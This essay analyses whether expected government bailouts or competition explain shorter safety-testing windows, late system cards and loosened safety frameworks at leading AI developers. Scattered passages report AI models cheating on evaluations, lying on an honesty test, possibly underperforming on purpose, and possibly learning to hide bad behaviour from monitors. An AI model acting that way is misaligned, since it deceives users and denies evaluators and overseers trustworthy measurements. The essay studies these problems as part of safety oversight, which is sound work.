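In a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) on 18 November, Warren suggested to Sacks and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios that OpenAI might be trying to "entangle itself with the federal government and the broader economy" so that the government would have no choice but to step in. Her evidence was the company's debt-backed deals, its losses and its requests for aid. These are consistent with such a strategy, but a company that simply wanted to build as fast as possible would also borrow heavily and ask for subsidies.

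Matthew Scherer, in the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, similarly treats Friar's remark as an early hint that the industry may ask for help. He reads a comment by Sacks the same way. A few weeks after refusing a bailout, Sacks wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that a reversal "would risk recession". Scherer also shows that a crash would affect many people. Roughly 60% of Americans now own shares, and in March 2026 the eight largest American technology companies made up 36% of the S&P 500 share index, against 15% for the top eight at the peak of the dot-com bubble.

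Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, argues that technology companies, unlike banks, are groups of talented people who go and work elsewhere when a company fails. This nearly happened at OpenAI when its board dismissed Altman and almost all the staff said they would leave for Microsoft. Scherer agrees that a technology company's collapse would not spread through the economy as a bank's can, which is one of his reasons for opposing a bailout. He is less confident that politicians will agree when share prices are falling.

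Sacks's two statements are compatible. A developer that fails alone can expect no help because its rivals will replace it, but officials might act if the whole industry were failing. Banking economists call the second case "too many to fail", and the prospect of such a rescue gives companies a reason to take the same risks as everyone else. A developer still has much less reason to neglect a danger that could ruin it alone, because if its model caused a disaster and competitors could serve its customers, the government could let it go under.

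Leicht doubts that officials could separate OpenAI from the rest of the industry, because its failure might destroy the deals and investor confidence on which other companies depend. But he never thought a bailout likely. OpenAI employs few people, most of them in a state that does not decide elections, and other companies could reuse its staff and computers. AI is also unpopular, and a crash would weaken the argument that it is strategically vital, since the industry would just have failed to earn what it had predicted. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist whom Albergotti quotes, is more open to the possibility. He argues that if winning a race with China is a matter of survival, it follows that the government should provide public money.

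Leicht thinks OpenAI benefits from looking too big to fail even if no rescue ever comes, because the impression discourages politicians from withdrawing support and reassures investors nervous about a bubble. He considers Friar's remark a setback for the company because it provoked the White House into a refusal and ended a useful ambiguity. His argument also implies that investors and managers may disagree about whether a rescue would come. If lenders expect one and managers do not, the company can borrow more cheaply and faces less scrutiny, but its managers have no reason to feel safe from the consequences of an accident.

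### From guarantees to government shareholdings

Warren wrote to Sacks to ask whether officials had prepared any "explicit or implicit backstop" for an AI company, which is close to what a researcher would want to know. Sacks had not answered by 28 January 2026. That day, Warren wrote to Altman to ask for the dates and participants of any conversations with the government about loan guarantees, and gave him until 13 February to reply.

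By the summer the discussion had moved on to whether the government would own part of the AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that possibility on 5 June. A day later, *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (Chen, 2026) reported talks with OpenAI, with no details settled. President Trump was still considering stakes at the start of November, according to *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article in a conservative magazine that opposes the idea.

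Unlike a guarantee, a government shareholding would not change the cheapest amount of testing for the developer in the testing model. If the state buys a fifth of the company, the other owners bear four fifths of any harm the company pays for and four fifths of the cost of delay. Both fall by the same proportion, so the cheapest choice is still 2.3 months of testing. The stake could affect safety in other ways. Officials would find it more embarrassing to let a company fail after putting public money into it, so its managers might expect more help. But the same officials might also demand a say in how it tests its models.

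Some proposals for state intervention would leave the owners worse off, and owners who feared that outcome would not regard intervention as protection. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) recommends running the companies' research like national laboratories and their computing like a public utility. Porcaro's *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (2026) considers a forced purchase. The US constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, but Porcaro argues that the government might be able to take control for much less than the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic hoped to list.

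A rescue would also have political opponents. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, urge Democrats to refuse one and argue that refusing could help the party build a lasting majority. So a developer's expectations of a rescue may depend partly on which party it thinks will be in power when it gets into trouble.

### What borrowing costs could reveal

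The interest rates lenders charge may be better evidence of whether a rescue is expected than public statements, because lenders have money at stake. Warren asked Altman how much government loan guarantees would reduce OpenAI's debt costs. The answer would show how much a formal guarantee was worth to the company, which would be very little if lenders already assumed a rescue.

OpenAI has relatively little debt. By late 2025, partners that supply its computing power, such as Oracle and CoreWeave, had borrowed much of the nearly $100 billion that paid for its data centres. The natural place to look for signs that lenders expected a federal backstop is therefore the extra interest they demanded from these partners, over the rate on safe government debt, in the days around 5 November. Neither Warren nor Albergotti makes this comparison.

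Its results would need careful interpretation. Let p be the chance that a borrower gets into default in a given year, L the share of the loan that lenders would then lose, and q the chance that the state would step in and repay them. If lenders only want to cover their expected losses, they charge extra interest of

p(1 − q)L

If lenders see a 4% chance of default, a loss of half the loan and no prospect of rescue, the extra interest is 2 percentage points. If they start to expect a one-in-four chance of rescue, it falls to 1.5 points. But Friar's remark may also have worried them, because a company that asks for a guarantee may need one. If they also raised their estimate of the chance of default from 4% to 5.3%, the extra interest would stay at about 2 points, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that nobody had taken the prospect of rescue seriously.

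Sacks's refusal on 6 November looks like a better test because it revealed nothing about OpenAI's accounts. A rise in borrowing costs that day would suggest that lenders had been hoping for help. But Altman's post on the same day also forecast that revenue would grow to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and lenders who believed him would have charged less. Comparing OpenAI's suppliers with other data-centre companies would remove some general market movement, but Sacks had ruled out a bailout for the whole industry, so those companies would have lost any hope of rescue too. The effect might also be small. The yields on German savings banks' bonds rose by only 0.06 of a percentage point relative to safe debt around the decision to end their guarantee.

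Private guarantees complicate later data on borrowing costs, because they would lower those costs just as a government guarantee would. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the chipmaker was considering a guarantee of $250 billion of debt for an OpenAI data-centre campus in Ohio. The talks are weak evidence that lenders were not certain Washington would repay them, since lenders who were certain would have no use for Nvidia's guarantee. They may still have thought a rescue fairly likely.

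Even perfect price data would mainly measure protection for lenders. It would show little about whether a developer expected regulators to overlook a violation, or expected the state to pay the victims of an accident that the company survived.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the main risks to their business. Anthropic's prospectus has more than 90 pages of them, and much of what the company writes there about the government is unfavourable. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company warns of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety. Anthropic also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could drive customers away. In June, Roytburg (2026) had already identified the government's power to shut the company down as a problem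 for the share sale in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*.

Press accounts differ on whether Anthropic's S-1 covers a government takeover. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists "possible nationalization" among the filing's political risks, while Porcaro thinks the filing may omit the risk of a seizure at a low price. Both could be right if the filing mentions nationalisation but not the price.

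Anthropic's risk factors don't show that it expects no protection. Lawyers write risk factors to cover whatever might reduce the value of the shares. Hope of a rescue would increase it, so a company has no reason to mention that hope there, and after the reaction to Friar it has a good reason not to. Many of the warnings are also standard. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies, especially government contractors, routinely warn about changes in policy.

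A prospectus is supposed to discuss competition, however. Mills reports that Anthropic ties its success to having the best frontier models and admits that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company also claims in the filing that it will lose to rivals unless its models help build their own successors. A search of such filings for the causes of weaker safety would find plenty about competition and little about expected rescue, regardless of what managers believed.

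One warning does concern the costs of an accident. Nolan reports that, according to the filing, a catastrophe could cost more than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. If a disaster cost more than Anthropic's insurance and assets could cover, the victims or the state would bear the rest. Anthropic's managers evidently know this could happen. The warning does not show whether they expect the government to pay, or whether they would test their models for longer if they were sure it would not.

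## Shorter safety testing and late safety reports

OpenAI had made its safety testing much shorter well before the backstop dispute of November 2025. On 10 April that year, the *Financial Times* reported that testers of its new models had days for work that used to take months. The order matters because moral hazard requires the belief in protection to come before the reduction in care.

### From six months to a few days

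The newspaper's eight sources were OpenAI employees and outside testers. They said testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023 and found worrying abilities only after two months, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a repost of a ZDNET article. The schedule gave testers less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two further complaints. OpenAI had promised to test specially trained versions of its models for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, because extra training can bring out abilities that an ordinary test misses. It had done this only with older, weaker models. Some tests also used checkpoints, versions saved before a model is final, which a former employee called bad practice.

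OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

A year earlier, OpenAI had hurried its tests of GPT-4o, according to a July 2024 *Washington Post* article reprinted by the Sun Journal. The company's leaders set a launch date in May, and staff completed the tests for catastrophic risks in one week. OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before those tests began. A member of the testing team said that a week was enough, but that the timing was "squeezed" and the team would not want to repeat it. The team had rehearsed beforehand and had agreed with management that OpenAI would launch an earlier version, which the team had already checked, if the tests found anything alarming. A spokesperson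 denied cutting corners and said the company would allow more time in future.

The single week covers only those tests. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen calculates from the system card that outside experts who tried to make GPT-4o misbehave had access from early March, about ten weeks before launch. They continued until late June, six weeks after launch. GPT-4o therefore had either one or ten weeks of testing before launch, depending on which tests one counts. GPT-4's six months are no easier to interpret, because its system card gives the month when OpenAI began recruiting testers but not how long each tester had the model.

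### How long outside evaluators had

Developers rarely publish how long their own staff test a model, but system cards and evaluators' reports sometimes state how long outsiders had. miclchen collected these figures up to April 2026 with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. METR, which appears often in the list, is a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio is a non-profit that studies biological risks.

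| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | a week or less |
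| OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These times do not fall steadily. METR had more time with o3 than the *Financial Times* story suggests, although it said the work was done "in a relatively short time" and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores (from TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). METR had the longest window with GPT-5, which it received four weeks before release and spent three weeks evaluating. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, 20 working days is appropriate for most of the severe risks it covers, and only the GPT-5 window was that long.

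Anthropic's evaluators had no more time than OpenAI's. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it had in mind would have taken too long to develop.

The only testing length miclchen found for Google DeepMind was "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, and the list has no entry for xAI. Many other evaluations have no published length, so the evaluations in the table may not be typical. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited time, access and information.

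Reports from later in 2026 are vaguer about testing time. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, including the model's unedited reasoning, but does not say how long the evaluation lasted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that UK AISI had "a limited amount of testing time". The institute did not complete its tests of how well a monitor could oversee Astra working as an agent. OpenAI released Astra anyway, although it was the company's first model to reach the highest risk level for cyberattacks (Critical) in its safety framework.

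### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024, Fortune (2025) reported in April. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, about three weeks after launch. It was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

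Google explained that it publishes a full technical report once per model family, after the family is generally available. Gülen (2025) notes in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google publishes such reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. That rule is reasonable for a laboratory prototype, but less so for a model that customers can already use. Google published the longer report in late June. Another Fortune article (2025) reports that British lawmakers nevertheless accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust in August, and that Google replied that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked the model.

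According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI launched two products in early 2025 without first publishing safety reports for them: Deep Research in February and GPT-4.1 on 14 April, four days after the *Financial Times* story. The company said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get its own system card. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and its model card is dated 20 August, six weeks later. In the meantime, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but outsiders could not see the results.

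Safety reports were already coming out late before 2025. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) came out 87 days after the model. The delay has not kept growing, since the GPT‑6 Astra card came out on 3 September 2026, the day the model began rolling out (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*).

Outsiders can't tell from a late safety report whether the tests were unfinished or only the report was. Either way, an American developer did not need state protection to publish late in spring 2025, because no law required a report and there was no penalty for a regulator to waive. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. But Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives the maximum fine under California's law as $1 million per violation, and Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 as close to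 $20 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. Expecting regulators to waive such a small fine can hardly affect a developer's choices.

### Disputes over testing commitments

Gallagher's article draws on the Midas Project, a watchdog that records changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. The group campaigns for stricter rules but also publishes the companies' responses.

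On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later said that Google had also done additional evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start. If so, customers used the newer model for a week while Google cited the evaluation of its predecessor.

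The allegation against xAI is simpler because its framework set a numerical limit. In August 2025 the company committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model made for coding.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cyberattack ability. Critics read the company's framework as requiring safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the requirement applied only to models that can also work independently over long periods, an ability it has no robust way to measure.

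All three companies relied on a narrow reading of their own rules, and nobody outside the companies had the authority to overrule them. A developer might choose a narrow reading because it expects leniency or because a broader one would delay a release, and the companies' answers don't show which motive applied.

### What the length of testing measures

Some evidence supports OpenAI's argument that automation does more in fewer days. When METR evaluated GPT-5, using AI to review the model's reasoning helped it judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and uncovered many cases of cheating (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). For Astra, OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for ways around the safeguards took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single AI chip. A thousand chips working in parallel would finish in less than nine days.

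Other work is harder to speed up. Apollo lacked the time to develop its experiments, and more computing power would not necessarily have helped. Studies of whether a model helps people do laboratory work take as long as the laboratory work does. A developer can partly make up for missing results by assuming the worst. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High risk for biological and chemical weapons, while noting that later laboratory studies might change its view. If the safeguards work, a developer that takes this precaution may be as careful as one that tests for longer.

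More testing time does not guarantee a clear answer either. METR tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. It also warned that future models might learn to hide bad behaviour from monitors, and that evaluators could check for this only with deep access to a developer's internal systems.

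The time before launch is also a poor measure of testing because evaluators can start on checkpoints before a model is finished. The total testing time may therefore be longer than the final days suggest. OpenAI describes such early access as part of its support for outside testers. But evaluators testing a checkpoint cannot find a danger that later training introduces, and METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 on an earlier checkpoint.

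A small update may also need less testing than a new model, although the Deep Think dispute shows that the amount of testing can depend heavily on who decides what counts as small. Frequent releases reduce the testing time per model even if total effort stays the same. A developer that tests six models a year for two weeks each does as much testing as one that tests a single model for twelve weeks.

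OpenAI has moved towards that pattern. Between GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it released at least five other models with new version numbers, or about one release every two months. Two smaller GPT-6 models followed on 22 September, but it scrapped another release around the end of that month (Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026)).

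Release pace is a useful sign of competition because outsiders can date every launch. But better tools also let a company finish models sooner, and expecting protection could lead it to release them faster.

### Protection or rivalry?

Competition is a better explanation than expected state protection for why safety tests began to get shorter. OpenAI shortened the GPT-4o tests eighteen months before the backstop dispute. At that time, President Biden was asking Congress for new AI laws, and the White House said it expected companies to keep their promises on testing. OpenAI's managers may already have believed that the state would help after a disaster, but the government was publicly signalling regulation.

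The *Financial Times* sources blamed the rush on competition from rivals such as Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Testers would know what managers said about deadlines, but probably not whether those managers also expected to be protected from the consequences of an accident. Such an expectation may have contributed, but it is unlikely to have been the only cause. In the earlier model of testing time, protection alone would cut testing from six months to one week only if the state absorbed more than 99% of the harm.

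Some launches did coincide with rivals' plans. OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. It released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 after declaring an internal "code red" over competition, though an executive told Fortune (2025) that the code red was not why the model came out that week and that it had been in development for many months. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, the new Deep Think and Gemini 3.1 Pro all came out in February 2026. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, the shortest window in the table.

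Much of this could be coincidence. Suppose a developer has three rivals, each releasing a model every 60 days on its own schedule. A launch date picked at random has a one-in-four chance of falling within a week of any given rival's launch, and a 58% chance of falling within a week of at least one. GPT-5 is also a clear counterexample. METR received it the day after xAI released Grok 4, and OpenAI still waited four weeks to release it.

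Differences between developers also offer little support for moral hazard. OpenAI was asking Washington for loans and tax credits in 2025, so if hopes of state support were shortening tests, OpenAI would be expected to give outside evaluators less time than Anthropic did. In February 2025, METR had about a week with a model from each company. Later that year, OpenAI gave METR two or three weeks, while Anthropic gave UK AISI about one week. But METR and UK AISI do different work, and their staffing may limit how long they spend on a model. In February, METR may have had only a week available for each model.

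Chinese developers are outside American protection, and they disclose far less. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested in private, and they may expect help from their own government. The count still shows that developers can fail to report on safety without expecting an American rescue.

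Some signs suggest that developers give more time to testing everyday quality than tail risk. OpenAI said that selected customers had spent several weeks helping to test GPT-5.2's performance, whereas METR had two weeks to look for dangerous abilities in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was released a month before GPT-5.2. Moral hazard and competition would both produce this pattern. The extensive work on Astra's cyber safeguards is evidence against it.

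If developers had been counting on a bailout, the White House's refusal on 6 November 2025 should have led them to test for longer. The testing windows that opened after that date were still short, at eight days for Opus 4.5, three working days for Opus 4.6 and eight days for GPT-5.5. This is only weak evidence against moral hazard, because the White House was refusing to rescue failing companies and did not address who would pay after a disaster.

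## Rewritten safety frameworks at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

Outsiders rarely know how long a company tested a model, but they can compare versions of its safety framework to see which promises changed and when. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all rewrote their frameworks in 2025, each loosening some promises and tightening others.

A company might replace "we will pause" with "we may pause" because it expects the state to bear part of the cost if something goes wrong, which would be moral hazard. But it might also fear that rivals will not pause, or have learned that the old rule would have delayed harmless models. Or its lawyers may have warned that new laws let regulators fine it for breaking its own published promises, in which case it may still intend to pause.

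These causes should change a framework's text in different ways. Expected protection should mainly lead a company to loosen its rules on catastrophes. Competition should lead it to add exceptions that depend on what rivals do. A company that has learned something would usually replace a rule instead of deleting it, and would tighten some rules while relaxing others. Legal caution should lead a company to remove numbers, deadlines and anything else that makes a breach easy to prove, and to add whatever the law requires.

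### What SaferAI found

The most detailed comparison of frameworks comes from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scores 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and responds to risks, and who makes the decisions. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

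Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. A company that adopted the best of the 12 companies' provisions on each criterion would score 51%, so an unrealistic standard explains only part of the low scores. The paper gives xAI's governance score as 16% in one place and 19% in another, so small gaps between companies mean little. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

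The scores measure only what companies wrote. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more or less than it promises, and that outsiders cannot tell which without independent audits. For example, reading OpenAI's framework would not have settled a dispute over whether the company still had its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team the month before. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

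The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also took companies' practices into account. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of evaluations and varied work with outside testers. xAI fell from fourth place overall to seventh and received a failing grade.

Only xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during SaferAI's study. SaferAI's before-and-after comparisons list only changes that lowered a score. Anyone relying on them would conclude that the companies had only weakened their promises, which the frameworks do not support.

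### xAI: from draft to legal document

xAI (2025) published a draft framework on 20 February 2025 and promised an update within three months. It took six, and xAI published the new version on 20 August. On 31 December, the day before California's law on frontier AI took effect, xAI issued another version, which states that it complies with that law. The latest known version, from xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026.

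| Subject | February 2025 draft | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of safeguards | xAI "will" use external testers | No promise | No promise |
| Telling the authorities about an imminent threat | "Would immediately notify" police | "May notify" them if it decides this is warranted | "Will" report incidents when the law requires it |
| Shutting down a dangerous system | "Would", temporarily | "May", temporarily | "May", temporarily |
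| Numerical limits | Examples only | Two limits | None |
| Harmful manipulation | Not a risk category | Not a risk category | Added |

Stelling and colleagues criticise the loss of outside testing and the change from "would" to "may". Both happened, but the draft was weaker than the comparison suggests. The draft applied only to future models that xAI had not begun to develop, and it said xAI's emergency response would "potentially" include the steps it listed. In August, xAI dropped the promise to have outsiders test its safeguards but still reported that independent assessors had measured its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

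xAI also tightened its framework in August. It set two limits for release: the one on lying, already described, and a requirement that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It described filters that block help with five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, which SaferAI considers the best published account of its kind.

The example limits in the draft may have been unworkable. On all four tests where xAI quoted an existing model's result, that result already exceeded the suggested limit. For practical virology, xAI suggested a limit of 15%, while the best model at the time scored 35.4%. A new model could have met such limits only by refusing many questions or by knowing less than its rivals. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's limits for cyber ability, and that the August version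 of the framework no longer contained them. xAI may have removed them because it had learned that they were badly chosen, or because it wanted to keep selling Grok 4.

One omission is harder to explain as the result of learning. In its draft framework, xAI said it intended to have safeguards against loss of control in place before a model was widely used inside the company. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the August version, points out that the new version does not mention internal deployment.

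The June 2026 wording fits legal caution best. xAI lists four responses to a serious incident, but the only one it says it "will" carry out is reporting to the authorities when the law requires it. It "may" carry out the other three. xAI also removed its two numerical limits at some point after Grok Code Fast 1 had plainly exceeded one of them. But it now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it will proceed with a model "only" if it judges the risks acceptable. It takes its main risk categories, including manipulation, from the EU's code of practice.

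Legal caution is a less certain explanation for the August changes, because California's governor had not yet signed the law. But the bill was already before the legislature, and a company can be sued over misleading public statements without any law on AI. The August text also applied to models that xAI was about to sell, so its lawyers had more reason to read it closely than a draft about future models.

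If legal caution explains the removal of the promises, that counts against one form of moral hazard. A company that expected regulators to overlook its violations would have little reason to remove promises those regulators could enforce, though it might still fear private lawsuits. The timing does not suggest political protection either, since Elon Musk, who controls xAI, had publicly fallen out with President Trump two months before the August version.

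### Google DeepMind: vaguer thresholds and wider coverage

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 4 February 2025, version 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Each version defines critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
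|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | "Substantially" faster progress, "e.g. 2x", than in 2020–2024 | "Substantially" faster than historical rates | As in 3.0 |
| Threshold for cyberattacks | Two, one of them a tenfold cut in an attacker's costs | One, with no figure | As in 3.0 |
| Oversight | Three named councils | "Appropriate governance function" | No body named |
| Pausing | May put deployment or development on hold | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
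| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Exploratory threshold | As in 3.0 |
| Internal use of models that speed up AI research | No approval required | Approval for large-scale use | Approval for high-risk use |
| Security against theft, for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 2+ |

The company also became vaguer about what it will do after releasing a model. Under version 2.0, it "will" use tests by people trying to defeat the safeguards to update its safety case, the written argument that a model's risks are acceptable. Under version 3.0, it "may" update the safety case if monitoring shows a need. Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's scores for this change and for the less precise thresholds.

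Other changes made the framework stricter. Version 2.0 required approval only before a model's general release to the public, while version 3.0 requires it before any external deployment of a model that has reached a critical level. The company removed the figure from the cyber threshold, but it also changed the baseline in a footnote. It used to measure the help a model gives attackers against the AI tools of 2024 and now measures it against a world without generative AI, so a model should reach the threshold sooner.

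Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. It also recommended stronger security against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the update an improvement overall but finds the new governance section thin.

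In a blog post about version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions of the critical levels. This is hard to reconcile with deleting "2x" and the tenfold cut in costs. It may have meant that it had narrowed the definitions to the worst threats, or that it now tests models against specific scenarios. The framework does not include those scenarios, so outsiders cannot check whether a model has reached the threshold.

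European law explains several of the additions. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework two months after the EU's code of practice, which also covers manipulation. In that version, the company promised a yearly update that would examine how well it had followed the framework, but in version 3.1 it reduced this to a yearly review. Legal caution could also explain the vaguer thresholds, because it is harder to prove that a company ignored a vague limit.

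Expecting a bailout is a poor explanation for these changes. Google earns large profits and is the least likely of the three companies to need one. It could still expect the government to compensate the victims of a catastrophe, but that would have given it little reason to extend its rules to manipulation, internal use and more external releases. Version 3.1 also doesn't show that Google became more careful after the White House ruled out a bailout in November 2025. That version is stricter in some ways, but it did not restore the figures or the names of the councils.

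### OpenAI: fewer categories and a competitor clause

OpenAI (2023) published its first Preparedness Framework as a beta version in December 2023. It replaced this with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025, five days after the *Financial Times* story about its shorter testing and one day before it released o3. The new version distinguishes tracked categories, for which OpenAI tests models and prepares safeguards, from research categories, which it is still studying. It changed the list of risks in several ways:

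- OpenAI removed persuasion altogether.
- It moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked risks to the research categories.
- It split up "model autonomy", continuing to track AI that improves itself but moving long-term independent action and self-replication to research.
- It added research categories for models that underperform on purpose in tests and for models that undermine their safeguards.

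OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet these criteria and said it would address persuasion through its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. The first version of the framework set its highest threshold for persuasion at a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest, which would be severe by most standards.

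Moral hazard does not explain well why OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. A developer that expected a government rescue would be most tempted to neglect sudden disasters, because those are the most likely to bring one. But OpenAI kept tracking biological, chemical and cyber risks and dropped persuasion, whose harm would probably be gradual and hard to trace. Competition is a better explanation, because a risk that OpenAI does not track cannot delay a release. The company may also have just applied its new criteria consistently.

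OpenAI returned to the topic in May 2026, when it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets Californian and European rules. The new framework covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic had published a similar compliance document in December 2025. Separate documents let a company describe its legal duties cautiously without weakening its voluntary promises, but they also make it harder for outsiders to know which promises count.

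One change to OpenAI's framework was smaller than news coverage suggested. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with safeguards. But the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so both versions allowed the release of a dangerous model if its safeguards were good enough.

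*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the AI Lab Watch blog, calls the new version clearly better than the old one. The post credits OpenAI with covering the risk that a model misbehaves while staff use it inside the company, but says the document is too vague about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work to be much of a commitment.

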